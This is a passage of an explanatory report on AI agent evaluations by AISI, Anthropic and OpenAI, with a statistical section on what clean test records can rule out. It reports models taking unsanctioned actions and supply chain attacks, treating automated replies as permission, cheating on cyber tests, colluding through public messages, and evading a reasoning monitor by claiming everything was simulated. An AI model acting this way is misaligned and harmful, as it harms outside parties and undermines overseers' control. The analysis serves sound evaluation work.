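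The 19 actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs. If they had been separate, random accidents, they would have affected about 18 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, though it accounted for only just over a third of the runs. Most came from one sustained line of activity, in which an agent was trying to complete its task. This pattern doesn't look like independent noise in each action. Chance could still have started the activity, if an unusual idea early in a run led the agent to a plan that it then pursued for hours.

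AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, again with the filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an unsanctioned attack on a software supplier in 29.2% of runs. The table lists this rate alongside those from other tests.

| Test | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, live internet: runs with any unsanctioned action | Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) |
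| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| | Five other models | 0 of 44 |
| AISI, simulation: runs with a completed attack | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| | GPT-5.5 | None |
| Anthropic, simulation: willingness to take a severely harmful action | Claude Mythos 5 | About 80% |
| | Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | About 30% |
| OpenAI's own test: going beyond the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
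| | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

The figures from OpenAI's test, which Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, put Astra and Sol in the opposite order from AISI's. In another OpenAI simulation, based on more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol.

One possible explanation is that AISI's percentages count completed attacks, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it attempts, although AISI also found that Astra engaged in a wider range of unsanctioned activity at a higher rate. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on situations closer to its own tests than to AISI's. Either way, Astra has no single wrong-action rate, because such a rate describes a model in a particular kind of situation.

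In its first search of about 141,000 records of exercises in which a Claude model might have reached the internet, Anthropic found three incidents involving six runs, or about 0.004% of the total. When Anthropic recreated one of those rare situations, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. The low overall rate mostly reflects how rarely the situation arose.

In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. This suggests that Astra understood that it needed permission and, in those cases, that it didn't have it. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra has the worst results of the three in the table, but there is more evidence that it recognised the relevant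 reason. AISI warns that Astra may have noticed that it was in a simulation, so it may have asked for permission as part of playing along.

All these tests put models under unusual pressure. Some of the tasks in AISI's July exercise had faulty instructions that made them appear impossible to solve within the rules, and AISI hadn't specifically told the agents not to deceive people. The rates therefore don't measure how often a model misbehaves in routine tasks, such as filing an expense claim. But AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of models' cyber capabilities, so the problem isn't confined to a few faulty exercises.

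### What a clean record leaves possible

The entries of zero in the table need care, because an agent can do nothing wrong in a test and still have a substantial wrong-action rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no wrong action in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that a clean record leaves possible at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

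The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The 95% means that if the true rate were higher than this, fewer than one test in 20 would show no failures.

| Runs without a wrong action | Highest rate still possible | Inflated claims to expect in 300,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 3 |

The original expense agent would pass a test of 1,000 claims 37% of the time. An employer would need to see about 3,000 clean claims to rule out a rate above 0.1%, and no number of clean claims would prove that the rate is zero.

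Most published experiments are far too small to find errors this rare in any one situation. Scherrer and colleagues sampled 30 answers for each clear scenario, and even if all 30 are right, an error rate of about 10% is still possible. Xu, Zhu and Yan, in *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, ran 50,400 trials across nine models and four dilemma scenarios. An even split would give 1,400 trials for each model in each scenario, and if all 1,400 were clean, a rate of about 0.2% would still be possible. GPT-5.5 had a clean record in AISI's simulation, but 50 clean runs would leave a rate of 6% possible, almost as high as Sol's measured rate.

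The bound also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose an engineer tests 20 kinds of claim 50 times each, and the agent treats all claims of the same kind the same way. She has 1,000 clean filings but has learned about only 20 kinds of claim, so the bound for new kinds is about 15% rather than 0.3%. Runs can also influence each other directly. In AISI's July exercise, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

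Even a correct bound applies only to situations like those in the test. If a trigger appears in one claim in 10,000, a test of 3,000 ordinary claims has a 74% chance of missing it. This hardly matters as long as the trigger appears only by chance. But an employee who discovers the trigger can put it in every claim she submits, and the agent will then inflate all of them.

Finally, the bound assumes that someone notices every wrong action. If a checker catches only half of them, at random, the bound doubles to 6/n. Real checkers don't miss cases at random. Anthropic tested whether an automated monitor that reads models' reasoning would have caught its three main incidents. It caught two and missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. If a monitor accepts every excuse of that kind, its clean reports put no limit on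 how often such cases occur.
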